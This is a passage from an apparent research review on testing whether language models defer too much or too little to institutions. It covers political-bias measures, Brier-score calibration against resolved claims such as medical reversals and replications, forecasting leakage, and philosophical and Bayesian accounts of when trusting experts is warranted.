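Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, built an "institutional trust" axis by hand from 13 items in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. It was one of ten axes, and its positive end combines confidence in institutions with trust in other people, which may not go together in models. They mainly tested whether four models could predict how people in different countries would answer. Institutional trust was the clearest failure for GPT-5.4, which overestimated trust in India and missed China's unusually high level. Even perfect predictions wouldn't have measured deference, because predicting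 other people's trust is a different task from trusting an institution.

*Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 43 models from 19 families on two dimensions chosen in advance. The first was partisan orientation on highly polarized topics such as abortion and immigration. The 41 models with usable answers averaged 0.23 on a scale from −1 (Republican) to +1 (Democratic). The second dimension was engagement with less polarized topics, including climate change, discrimination and misinformation. But climate change is one of the most polarized issues in American surveys, so the engagement scores probably reflect part of the partisan difference. Peng and colleagues did find a relationship between a model's partisan category and its type of engagement (p = 0.042), but that test isn't reliable because it had at most 34 models spread over 12 combinations.

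An axis chosen in advance may also measure something other than its label. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models the Political Compass Test and two similar questionnaires, SapplyValues and 8Values. The economic axes agreed closely, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.91. The Compass's social axis, which supposedly runs from libertarian to authoritarian, correlated at only 0.03 with SapplyValues' authority axis but at 0.72 with its cultural progressivism axis. A model in the "libertarian" half of the Compass is therefore probably progressive, but its score is almost no guide to its attitude to authority, let alone to whether it believes what agencies say.

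The exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern. Sakhawat and colleagues give the correlation with progressivism as −0.643 before reversing a scale and 0.719 after. Reversing a scale changes only the sign, so these two numbers must come from different data. The published p-value for the economic axes, about 10⁻²⁸, is also far smaller than 26 models could produce. It would fit about 70 rows, which the seven models in their test of prompt wording would supply with ten wordings each, so the correlations may rest on seven models rather than 26.

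The Political Compass also weights its questions unequally. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) worked out the hidden weights and found that switching between the extreme answers moves the score by an average of 1.11 points on an economic question but only 0.47 on a social one. These weights were chosen for human respondents and may not suit models.

Bućan and colleagues showed that political axes can be hard to move separately. They gave seven models 12 political personas and a 70-item questionnaire with four axes (economic, diplomatic, government and society). The persona explained 88% of the variance in economic scores, and the choice of model explained less than 3%. In Sakhawat and colleagues' study, the model explained more than 90% of the variance because they varied only the wording of the prompt, not the persona. The share of variance a component explains therefore depends on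 what the researcher varied.

In a follow-up with four new personas, the prompts specified a position on economics and on government power but not on the society axis, which runs from tradition to progress. Each model's society scores still spanned 32 to 62 points across the four personas, compared with 50 to 83 on the economic axis. The authoritarian right-wing persona moved all seven models to the traditional side, and the other three left them all on the progressive side. The models may have learned that these views usually go together, or the questionnaire's items may measure more than one axis at once. Bućan and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. In both cases, a prompt that asks a model to trust public agencies could also change its partisan lean, so an experiment on deference has to measure both.

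Another approach avoids the shortage of models by looking for political axes inside a single model. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues wrote roughly 10,000 left- and right-leaning statements on four dimensions and recorded the activations of eight open models on each one. For each dimension, they calculated a direction that separated the two sides. In Llama3-8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing idea, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for authority, a right-wing one, in an early layer and −0.17 in a late layer.

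Hu and colleagues say that their method disentangles the concepts, but they applied it to both layers, so the difference between the layers reflects how the model processes text. Two directions can therefore look like one axis or two depending on the layer. The researchers' labels also defined the dimensions, and "authority" here means support for state power over individual liberty. A researcher could compare this direction with the one Kumar and Chopra found for following a "verified source". If the two were unrelated in the layers that influence the answer, believing sources and favoring state authority would be separate inside the model as well as in its answers.

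## Scoring deference against the truth on contested claims

A model's position on the deference axis doesn't measure how often it is right. Agreeing with an agency is a mistake only when the agency is wrong. To find out whether deference leads a model into error, a researcher needs contested claims that later evidence has settled, including some that the institution got wrong. The researcher then asks the model how probable each claim is, instead of asking for a yes or no. A model that merely defers will give official positions about the same high probability whether they were right or wrong, while one that draws on knowledge of the subject will give lower probabilities to the wrong ones.

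### The Brier score and the calibration curve

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what turned out to be true. For one claim, it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the model gave and o is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. The score for a set of claims is the average. It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives 0.25 as the baseline for a forecaster who always says 0.5. Squaring makes confident errors expensive. Giving 0.95 to one false claim costs as much as giving 0.95 to 361 true ones.

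To draw a calibration curve, the researcher groups claims by the probability the model gave them and plots the share of each group that proved true. Of the claims given 0.6 to 0.7, for example, about 65% should be true. If the share is lower, the model was too confident that the claims were true. The model's probabilities should also help distinguish true claims from false ones. As *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) points out, giving every study a 30% chance of replicating is perfectly calibrated if 30% replicate, but it provides no information about which ones will.

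Suppose later evidence has resolved 100 claims, and the official position was right on 80 of them. One model always gives the official position a probability of 0.95, and another always gives it 0.80. A third, discerning model gives 0.95 to 70 of the right positions, 0.60 to the other 10 right ones and 0.40 to the 20 wrong ones. Their scores are

always 0.95: 0.80 × 0.05² + 0.20 × 0.95² = 0.1825

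always 0.80: 0.80 × 0.20² + 0.20 × 0.80² = 0.16

discerning: 0.70 × 0.05² + 0.10 × 0.40² + 0.20 × 0.40² ≈ 0.050

Statisticians split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the claims. It equals b(1 − b), where b is the share of official positions that were right, which gives 0.16 here. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share that proved true in each group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, so it is high when a model's probabilities separate right positions from wrong ones. The last row of the table assigns the discerning model's probabilities to the claims at random.

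| Model | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.95 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.1825 |
| Always 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Discerning | 0.050 | 0.16 | 0.050 |
| Same probabilities, assigned at random | 0.052 | 0 | 0.212 |

The discerning model's average probability is 0.805, so it is about as skeptical overall as the model that always says 0.80. It scores better because it doubts the right claims. The same amount of doubt, spread at random, scores worse than always saying 0.95. General skepticism helps only until the model's average matches the institution's record. Lowering a constant probability from 0.95 to 0.80 improves the score, but lowering it further to 0.65 brings the score back to 0.1825. The discerning model also has a larger calibration error than either constant model, since it was too cautious about the claims it gave 0.60 and 0.40. A researcher who looked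 only at calibration would therefore prefer a model that gives every claim the same probability.

A poor score doesn't establish that deference caused it, because the evidence available at the time may also have favored the wrong position. As in the source experiments, the researcher has to compare answers with and without the institution's name. Suppose that without the name, a model assigns a probability of 0.85 to the 80 right positions and 0.45 to the 20 wrong ones, for a score of 0.059. With the name, it assigns 0.93 and 0.90, for a score of 0.166. Naming the institution improved the answers on the 80 right positions but made the score almost three times worse, because the model then barely distinguished right positions from wrong ones.

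### Past reversals of medical advice

Medicine has many positions that experts once endorsed and later abandoned. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) assembles 45,134 clinical claims, including 395 practices that were standard until a randomized trial overturned them. A researcher could compare the probabilities a model gives to these practices with those it gives to equally well-supported practices that survived, but this collection doesn't allow a fair comparison. Among the claims with the highest evidence grade, all the false ones come from a catalog of reversals and all the true ones from a list of community health recommendations, so a model could tell them apart by their style.

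Reviews by Cochrane, an international organization that assesses medical evidence, avoid that problem because the old and new verdicts appear in the same kind of document. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. On 512 of them, the verdict had changed between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". When asked for the verdict on these 512 questions, eight models gave the outdated one 32–41% of the time.

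That range is less alarming than it sounds, because a model guessing at random among the three possible verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time. Six of the eight models matched the outdated verdicts better than the latest ones, but only by small margins. For 237 of the questions, the outdated verdict was "not enough information". In 2011, for instance, reviewers said they needed larger studies to judge whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, and in 2019 they found a possible small benefit. A model that repeats the 2011 verdict is out of date rather than too trusting, since the earlier reviewers weren't wrong.

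*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models still give outdated advice. It uses 721 multiple-choice questions about revised clinical guidelines, each with the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time, the outdated advice 15.1%, and the two wrong answers only 2.9% combined, so most of its wrong choices were outdated advice. When the question asked what an earlier guideline had said, the models' accuracy was only 25–54% of their accuracy on current guidelines. This complicates any test based on reversals, because a model can't defer to an earlier position that it can't recall.

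Giving a model the new guideline doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models the old recommendation and the updated evidence for 1,709 revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the changes but fully incorporated only 77.9% into its advice. Deference to the old guideline explains little of this kind of failure, at least in Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely. It fully incorporated 58.5% of the revisions but kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. More often it omitted a detail or condition, or misstated the strength of the recommendation.

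Both guideline studies treat the newer advice as correct. That is usually reasonable, but the CDC's 2025 change on vaccines and autism shows that a newer official position can have less evidence behind it than the one it replaced. A reversal counts as resolving a claim only if better evidence, such as a large trial, caused it.

#### Famous errors and remembered outcomes

A test set made up only of well-known institutional mistakes will overrate contrarian models. If the official position was wrong on every claim, a model that always gives it a probability of 0.05 scores 0.0025, which is almost perfect. On the set where the official position was right 80 times in 100, the same model scores 0.72. A researcher using the Cochrane reviews can reduce this bias by including the 1,023 questions whose verdict held up along with the 512 whose verdict changed. Even those aren't a random sample, because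 reviewers are more likely to update a review when new evidence appears. It would be better to take every recommendation in a guideline published on a certain date, and only then look up which ones held up.

Outcome leakage is harder to fix. It occurs when a model's training text, or the test question itself, contains information about how a claim turned out. Many doctors prescribed hormone therapy to protect women from heart disease after menopause, until a large trial in 2002 found no such protection. A model that gives the old claim a low probability today has probably read about the trial, so its answer doesn't show that it would have doubted the claim in 2001. Asking the model to answer as if it were 2001 doesn't help much because, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains, models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from later.

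Reversals are therefore useful mainly when a model still endorses advice that a trial overturned long ago, because leakage can't explain that. The model might still endorse the advice because it appears often in the training text. Vladika and colleagues searched the text used to train OLMo 2 and found that it mentioned older Cochrane reviews more often than recent ones. A model could repeat an old verdict because it was common, without giving Cochrane's authority any weight.

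### Questions resolved after training

A model can't remember an event that happened after its training ended. To use this in a deference test, the researcher needs official forecasts, such as a central bank's forecast of inflation or a health agency's projection of flu deaths. The researcher records the model's probabilities before the figures come out, with and without the institution's name, and scores them afterward. Choosing the questions in advance also prevents the researcher from picking only those the institution got wrong.

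No study covered here has done this with official forecasts, but many have scored models' predictions of future events. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from a prediction market, where people trade on the outcomes of events. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, only a little better than giving every question a probability of 0.5. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, typically score 0.15–0.20 on similar questions.

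Newer systems have largely caught up. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, although its human forecasts dated from 2024. *AI forecasting in 2026* still found professional forecasters ahead of individual bots on another leaderboard.

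ForecastBench also offers a close parallel to deference. For many questions, it shows forecasters the current market price, which, like an official position, is a respected estimate they can copy, adjust or ignore. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after correction for the number of tests. On an index where higher is better and always answering 0.5 scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

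These models benefited from relying on the market and would have scored better if they had relied on it more. A deference test needs the same kind of baseline. In the 100-claim example, the baseline is 0.16, the score for assigning every official position a probability of 0.80. A model that departs from the institution but scores worse than 0.16 is more independent than the baseline but less accurate.

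Models that agree with a strong source may still differ in how much they rely on it. Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models forecast all 104 matches. They picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none beat the betting market's Brier score. But the share of forecasts that cited the market ranged from 12% to 100% across models.

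#### How leakage inflates a score

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often ask a model to "predict" events that have already happened. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, shows how easily outcomes leak into these tests. The study asked four models whether 675 cancer trials had run to completion. One source of leakage was the registry's enrollment figure, which for a trial that stopped early is the number of patients enrolled before the stop. The models also recognized many of the trials from their design alone, returning the exact registry number for 43–69% of them without being given a title or registry number.

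Fezzi used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the models ranked the trials. AUC is the chance that a completed trial gets a higher probability than a stopped one, so guessing gives 0.5. With enrollment removed, GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on the 675 trials but 0.647 on 136 trials whose outcome became final after its training. Some of the drop may be because those 136 trials were harder, but the lower figure is the safer estimate of its skill.

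The study also found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked trials well, with an AUC of 0.767, but gave poor probabilities. It answered 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.185 for always giving the true completion rate. After Fezzi rescaled its probabilities, the score improved to 0.148. An overconfident model could easily look deferential, since it would give extreme probabilities to wrong official positions as well as right ones. The researcher should therefore report scores before and after rescaling.

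A popular check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applied a similar comparison to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so leakage was impossible. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, which usually counts as evidence of leakage. Training legitimately gives models more information about the period just before their cutoff, and that information becomes outdated. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended before any of the outcomes.

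They also work out how much a partial memory is worth. Suppose the model's answer is a blend of its honest forecast and the outcome it half remembers, with weight w on the outcome. The leak then removes a share

w(2 − w)

of the honest Brier score. If a model would honestly have given 0.60 to a claim that proved true, its score would be 0.16. With w = 0.5, its answer becomes 0.80 and its score 0.04, so half of the leaked information removes three quarters of the error. Under this model, leakage inflates scores most on outcomes that surprised people and that the training text covered heavily. Famous institutional errors fit both descriptions. They are the claims that best separate a deferential model from a discerning one, and also the claims on which memory is most likely to pass for discernment.

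Even the choice of question can reveal an outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Journalists write less about it afterward, so a researcher who draws questions from later news will rarely ask about it. A question about a company is therefore a hint that the company survived. Similarly, a question about an obscure recommendation from decades ago is a hint that someone later overturned it.

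### Replication results

Repeating a published study with new participants provides a fairly objective check on the original claim. Peer review gives a journal article institutional standing, even though the article isn't the official position of a public body. That standing is a poor guide to whether the finding will hold up. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), part of a large project known as SCORE, evaluated replication success by 13 methods. The share of successes ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. If half of a set of claims replicate, a model that gives each one a probability of 0.95 because a journal published it gets a Brier score of about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving each one 0.5. Because the range across methods is so wide, the same model could look deferential or discerning depending on how researchers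 define success, so they should fix the definition in advance.

The Center for Open Science ran a public competition in 2025 and 2026 for automated methods of predicting whether claims would replicate. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* compares the rounds. The last two columns give the share of claims that replicated among those with predictions in the highest and lowest fifths.

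| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Top fifth | Bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points more than the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

In the first round, about half of the claims replicated whatever probability the teams gave them, so the calibration curve was flat. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* shows that in the second round, claims given higher probabilities replicated more often. In the third, the teams could still tell which claims were more likely to replicate, but the claims they were most sure of replicated much less often than predicted. This may be because the teams had learned from the earlier rounds, in which 52% and 55% of claims replicated, compared with only 46% in the third. A model that has learned how reliable an institution used to be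 could make the same mistake.

A model trained to imitate experts' judgments may still be unable to tell true claims from false ones. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three AI systems trained to predict experts' judgments of whether claims would replicate. They matched the distribution of those judgments modestly well but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

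Small samples can also make a model look better than it is. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) used models to simulate the participants in 14 studies, nine of which had replicated. The best model had an F1 score of 77%, which combines the share of positive cases a method finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. If "replicable" is the positive class, calling every study replicable would score 78%.

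Famous cases are a problem here, as they are in medicine. The theory that self-control runs out with use failed a large replication in 2016, but that result was widely reported and is probably in most models' training data. Unpublished replications of little-known studies are a better test, and the researcher should include both successful and failed ones.

### Whether stated confidence carries information

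All these scores assume that a model's stated probability reflects something about the claim. *ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) was an early test of this assumption. It collected 8,094 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, each labeled with the experts' confidence level, and asked models to name the level. The models were right at most 47% of the time, and they consistently overstated the experts' confidence in statements with low or medium confidence. A model that presents a tentative finding as settled misstates the panel's position, even though a yes-or-no test would count it as agreeing.

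The same weakness appears in medicine. Tayebi Arasteh asked 22 open models to grade the evidence behind clinical claims on a four-level scale. Excluding six models that gave no usable answers, the median accuracy was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A simple classifier using the models' activations got about 47%, but a method that only counted words separated the grades better, so the activations may contain little information beyond the claim's vocabulary.

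A model may also state much the same confidence about everything. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), in which models tried to identify a young author's writing, found that average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100 across models. DeepSeek V4's confidence stayed close to 88, and Grok 4.5 was more confident when it was wrong. If two models differ by 20 points in their confidence in official positions, the researcher should check whether they differ by as much on everything else.

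Dolan (2025), in *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding*, reports on a preprint in which Manny Rayner compared models' confidence on political claims. Rayner gave Grok-4, GPT-5, Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Chat ten polarizing statements in five incompatible pairs, such as that the Earth is 6,000 years old and that it is about 4.5 billion years old. Each model had to argue that the statement was true, argue that it was false or decline, and give its confidence from 0 to 1. All five reached the same verdict on nine of the ten statements. They differed only on the claim that life probably arises quickly on Earth-like planets. The models were less confident about both statements on that subject, which scientists haven't settled.

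Lower confidence on an open question is a good sign, but it could come from weighing the evidence or from repeating scientists' own doubts. The other statements don't separate the explanations either. On climate change and evolution, the official position, the expert consensus and the view more common on the left agree. On whether Donald Trump is a "chronic liar", there is no official position to defer to. Ten statements are also too few for a calibration curve, and none is a case where an institution proved wrong.

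The agreement among models may not extend far beyond these statements. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models in November 2025 to rate the credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. Two fast versions of Grok gave it 70–75, while every model without a similar fast configuration, including Grok 4, gave it 15–35. In a study by the company Lenz, five AI systems rated claims on a four-step scale from true to false, and their verdicts were at least two steps apart for 34% of the claims.

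### The origin of COVID-19

Some contested claims have no known answer to score against. Institutions openly disagree about whether the COVID-19 virus first reached people from an animal or through a laboratory accident, and the question is still unresolved. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin, while other bodies have been less certain.

| Source of the judgment | Favored origin | How strongly |
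|---|---|---|
| White House, 2025 | Laboratory | Stated as fact |
| CIA, January 2025 | Laboratory | Low confidence |
| FBI, 2023 | Laboratory | Moderate confidence |
| US Department of Energy, 2023 | Laboratory | Low confidence |
| US National Intelligence Council and four agencies, 2023 | Animal | Low confidence |
| German foreign intelligence service, 2020 (reported by the press in 2025) | Laboratory | 80–95% |
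| World Health Organization advisory group, June 2025 | Animal | Laboratory leak not ruled out |
| 168 experts surveyed by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 2024 | Animal | On average, 21% for a research accident |

Suppose a model gives a laboratory origin a probability of 0.35. The researcher can say that this falls between the average expert's estimate and the German one, and that a model answering 0.01 would be far more certain than most of these bodies. But the researcher can't say that 0.35 is a good estimate, because that depends on which probability is right given today's evidence, and that is in dispute. The model's expected Brier score is 0.02 worse than the best possible if the right probability is 0.21, and 0.20 worse if it is 0.80.

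Averaging the judgments wouldn't settle the question. "Low confidence" describes the quality of an agency's evidence, not a probability, so most rows have no number to average. The judgments also aren't independent, since the American agencies share much of their intelligence. Tulsi Gabbard, who became director of national intelligence in 2025, has accused Anthony Fauci, the government's former infectious disease chief, of influencing the agencies' conclusions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory*. If that were true, the table would understate the agencies' support for a laboratory origin.

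The comparison can't identify deference either, since a model that answers 0.21 might have reached the experts' figure on its own. Official bodies disagree, so almost any answer agrees with one of them. The researcher can still attribute the same summary of the evidence to the White House and to the World Health Organization and see whether the model's probability changes. This would show which body the model follows, but not whether it should. If the researcher records the answer and its date, it could be scored later if decisive evidence appeared, but it would add only one claim to the set. A model that answered 0.35 would score 0.42 if the virus came from a laboratory and 0.12 if it didn't, regardless of how well it had reasoned.

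## Deciding when deference is warranted

A researcher can judge whether a model's deference to an institution was warranted even when the correct answer isn't known, as with the origin of COVID-19. Deference is warranted when a well-informed reasoner would also defer, given the institution's reliability on the question. Philosophers disagree about when such a reasoner would defer, and the answer affects which responses a researcher should count as mistakes.

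### Whether to rely on experts, and how far

John Hardwig made the classic case for dependence in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He cited a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have checked all the evidence for the result. Hardwig preferred to conclude that people can know things because of evidence that others hold, rather than that nobody knows the result. If a layperson has good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a claim, the layperson has good reason to believe it, and insisting on working it out alone can be irrational.

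Paul Feyerabend argued in *Science in a Free Society* (1978) that it is irresponsible for laypeople to accept the judgment of scientists and physicians without examining it, since experts make mistakes and overrate their own work. His best evidence was the jury trial, where a lawyer with no scientific training can learn enough to expose an expert witness's errors. But a lawyer works on one case for weeks, often with another expert's help. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine has neither the time nor the help, and would have to trust other experts while checking the first.

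Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) is about a layperson who has to choose between two experts who disagree. He identified five kinds of evidence the layperson could use:

- the arguments each expert gives, including how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their credentials
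- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman argued that laypeople can often judge an expert's track record even when they can't follow the expert's reasoning. For example, someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still check whether it happens on the day an astronomer predicted. This method is weaker for claims that take decades to resolve, such as the effect of a tax reform on growth. Other kinds of evidence can also mislead, because a fluent speaker may win an argument while being wrong, and an expert's many supporters may only be repeating what the expert said.

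Linda Zagzebski argued in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that once laypeople have found a reliable expert, their own reasons should no longer count. In her view, if they conscientiously judge that the expert is more likely than they are to reach the truth, the expert's belief replaces their own reasons for and against the claim.

Suppose an authority answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, I answer 70% correctly, and our errors are unrelated. Out of every 100 questions, we disagree on 34 on average, and the authority is right on 27 of those. If I always follow the authority, I am right 90% of the time. If I follow my own view in a random half of our disagreements, I am right only 80% of the time.

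Jennifer Lackey replied in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) that people who set aside their own reasons can't use them to notice when an authority tells them something monstrous. She would instead treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are weighed with the other evidence. Defenders of Zagzebski's position, such as Thomas Grundmann, answer that people set aside only their reasons about the claim and keep their reasons to doubt the authority. But these two kinds of reasons are hard to separate, because an outrageous claim is itself a reason to doubt whoever makes it.

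The arithmetic also assumes that I choose at random when to overrule the authority. Suppose I have unusually good evidence on 20% of questions and am right about those 99% of the time. If I trust myself on those and the authority on the rest, I am right 91.8% of the time, which beats always deferring. This favors Lackey, but only if I can tell which questions those are. Whether a language model should treat an agency as an authority or an adviser therefore depends partly on how well the model's confidence matches its knowledge.

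### How much an endorsement is worth

Bayes' rule gives Lackey's view a precise form. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. An endorsement changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(endorsement if the claim is true) / P(endorsement if the claim is false)

Suppose a public body endorses 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Its endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5. A claim with a probability of 0.30 has odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. The endorsement raises the odds to 1.93, which is a probability of about 0.66. If the body considers the claim and declines to endorse it, the refusal multiplies the original odds by 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125, and the probability falls to about 0.05.

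An agency's reliability depends on how often it endorses true claims and how often it endorses false ones. An agency that endorsed every claim would endorse all the true ones, but its endorsement would be no evidence that a claim is true. A list of an agency's correct statements therefore can't establish its reliability, because it omits how often the agency endorses false claims.

The rates also depend on what the body stands to gain. An agency might report that its own program works 95% of the time when it does and 80% of the time when it doesn't. Such a report multiplies the odds that the program works by only 1.19, which raises a probability of 0.30 to 0.34. If the same agency would admit failure 15% of the time when the program fails but only 0.5% of the time when it works, an admission multiplies the odds of failure by 30.

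Loi calls this second type of evidence a costly signal and gives the example of a tobacco executive who acknowledges health risks. He adds that the statement must really come from the source and that the cost must be genuine. A speaker can concede a small point to seem honest about a larger one.

Researchers can also use the formula to measure excess deference. They record the probability a model assigns to the claim before and after they name the institution, then divide the new odds by the old. If the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.95, the odds have multiplied by about 44. The warranted multiplier for the body described above was 4.5, so the model responded as if about two and a half such bodies had independently endorsed the claim. If the probability had risen only to 0.40, the model would have deferred too little.

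### Three bodies or one

If three bodies with these rates endorse the claim independently, their endorsements multiply the odds by 4.5³, or about 91, and raise the probability to about 0.975. If two of them copy the first, their endorsements add no evidence. Goldman made this point with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Since they would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, the number of followers is not evidence that the guru is right.

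Real institutions are often somewhere in between. If a second body copies the first with probability c and otherwise judges for itself, its agreement multiplies the odds by

(c + 0.9(1 − c)) / (c + 0.2(1 − c))

With c = 0.5 this is about 1.58. The table starts from a probability of 0.30 in every row.

| Endorsements | Odds multiplied by | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 4.5 | 0.66 |
| Three bodies, two of which copy the first | 4.5 | 0.66 |
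| Three bodies, two of which each have an even chance of copying the first | 11.3 | 0.83 |
| Three independent bodies | 91.1 | 0.975 |

Jury theorems extend this reasoning to large groups. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

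Experts usually read the same studies, so their judgments are hard to treat as independent. Franz Dietrich and Christian List modeled jurors who all see the same evidence in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2004). However large the jury, its chance of being right can't exceed the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If a drug's trials point the wrong way in one case out of ten, the collective verdict of a thousand agencies reading those trials can't be more than 90% reliable. The agencies can still catch each other's misreadings, so a second review of the same evidence adds some support, though less than a new trial would.

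### Criteria for coding each claim

Researchers won't know the two endorsement rates for most claims, but they can record the features that raise or lower those rates before seeing any model's answers.

| Criterion | What the coder records | Effect on warranted deference |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | How the body's past claims of this type turned out, including false claims it endorsed | Sets the starting multiplier |
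| Independence | Whether other bodies that agree used separate evidence, reviewed the same evidence or copied | Determines how much their agreement adds |
| Incentives | Whether the body or its superiors gain if people believe the claim | Lowers the weight of convenient claims and raises that of costly ones |
| Openness to correction | Whether the body publishes its methods, takes outside criticism and corrects errors | Raises confidence that an old position still reflects the evidence |
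| Fact or value | Whether evidence alone could settle the claim | Limits the multiplier to the factual part |
| Expert consensus | Whether specialists agree with the body, disagree with it or are divided | If they disagree, their view needs its own multiplier |

The fact-or-value row determines whether the other rows apply, so points should not be added up across the rows. A body with an excellent track record, open methods and no conflict of interest would score well on most rows, but it would have no special authority on whether privacy matters more than security, which is a question of values.

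One claim from the crossed item set shows how the codes work. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a $15 minimum wage would reduce employment by 1.4 million. The claim is factual, and the office explains its methods, reviews its past forecasts, and has no obvious stake in the answer. A model should therefore move toward the estimate, but it shouldn't treat the question as settled, because economists are divided.

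The CDC's 2025 statement on vaccines and autism also addresses a factual question, and the agency has a long record on vaccines. But political appointees reportedly changed the agency's position without involving the relevant staff, and specialists rejected the new statement. The agency's record came from a different process, so it is a poor guide to the statement's reliability. A coder who recorded only the agency's name would miss this difference.

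Loi would object to any fixed list. He argues that the consequences of departing from an expected position vary too much between institutions to write the rules in advance, and he wants models to reason about sources case by case. That is a reasonable objection to training a model on a checklist, but a test needs fixed codes because a researcher who adjusts the standard after seeing each answer can justify any result.

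Loi's proposals are still useful to coders. He distinguishes verification, where anyone can inspect the argument, from testimony, where they must partly rely on the speaker. The validity of a mathematical proof does not depend on who wrote it, but an agency's reliability matters a great deal when it reports what it found in confidential hospital records. Many claims involve both verification and testimony, and Loi recommends assessing the parts separately. He also says that expectations about a source should rest on its documented commitments rather than stereotypes, which is especially good advice for the incentives row.

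That row is where a coder's own politics can do the most damage, because people find it easy to see the other side's motives. Two coders with different politics should therefore code every claim independently. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If raters agree on 85% of the claims and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is 0.625. When a row has a much lower κ than the others, its definition needs rewriting.

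The researcher can then use the codes to test whether a model defers selectively. If it does, naming the institution should shift its answers a good deal on claims coded as warranting deference and little on the others. Average shifts of 25 and 5 points would mean the model is deferring selectively, while shifts of 25 and 24 would mean it responds to the institution's name whether or not deference is warranted.

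### A reasoner that millions of people consult

Hardwig and Goldman wrote about individual people. A language model has been trained on far more of the technical literature than any layperson has read, and often on a wider range of it than a specialist has read. It can compare an agency's summary with the studies behind it, so one of the main reasons for a layperson to defer applies less strongly to the model.

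Wide reading helps only if the model can judge what it has read. *Whose Facts Win?* found that repeating a table swayed models much more than adding a source did, so they are prone to mistake copies for independent evidence. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, models' confidence on obscure questions was barely related to whether they knew the answer. A model with these weaknesses can't reliably tell when to overrule an authority, and on many topics it would do better to follow one.

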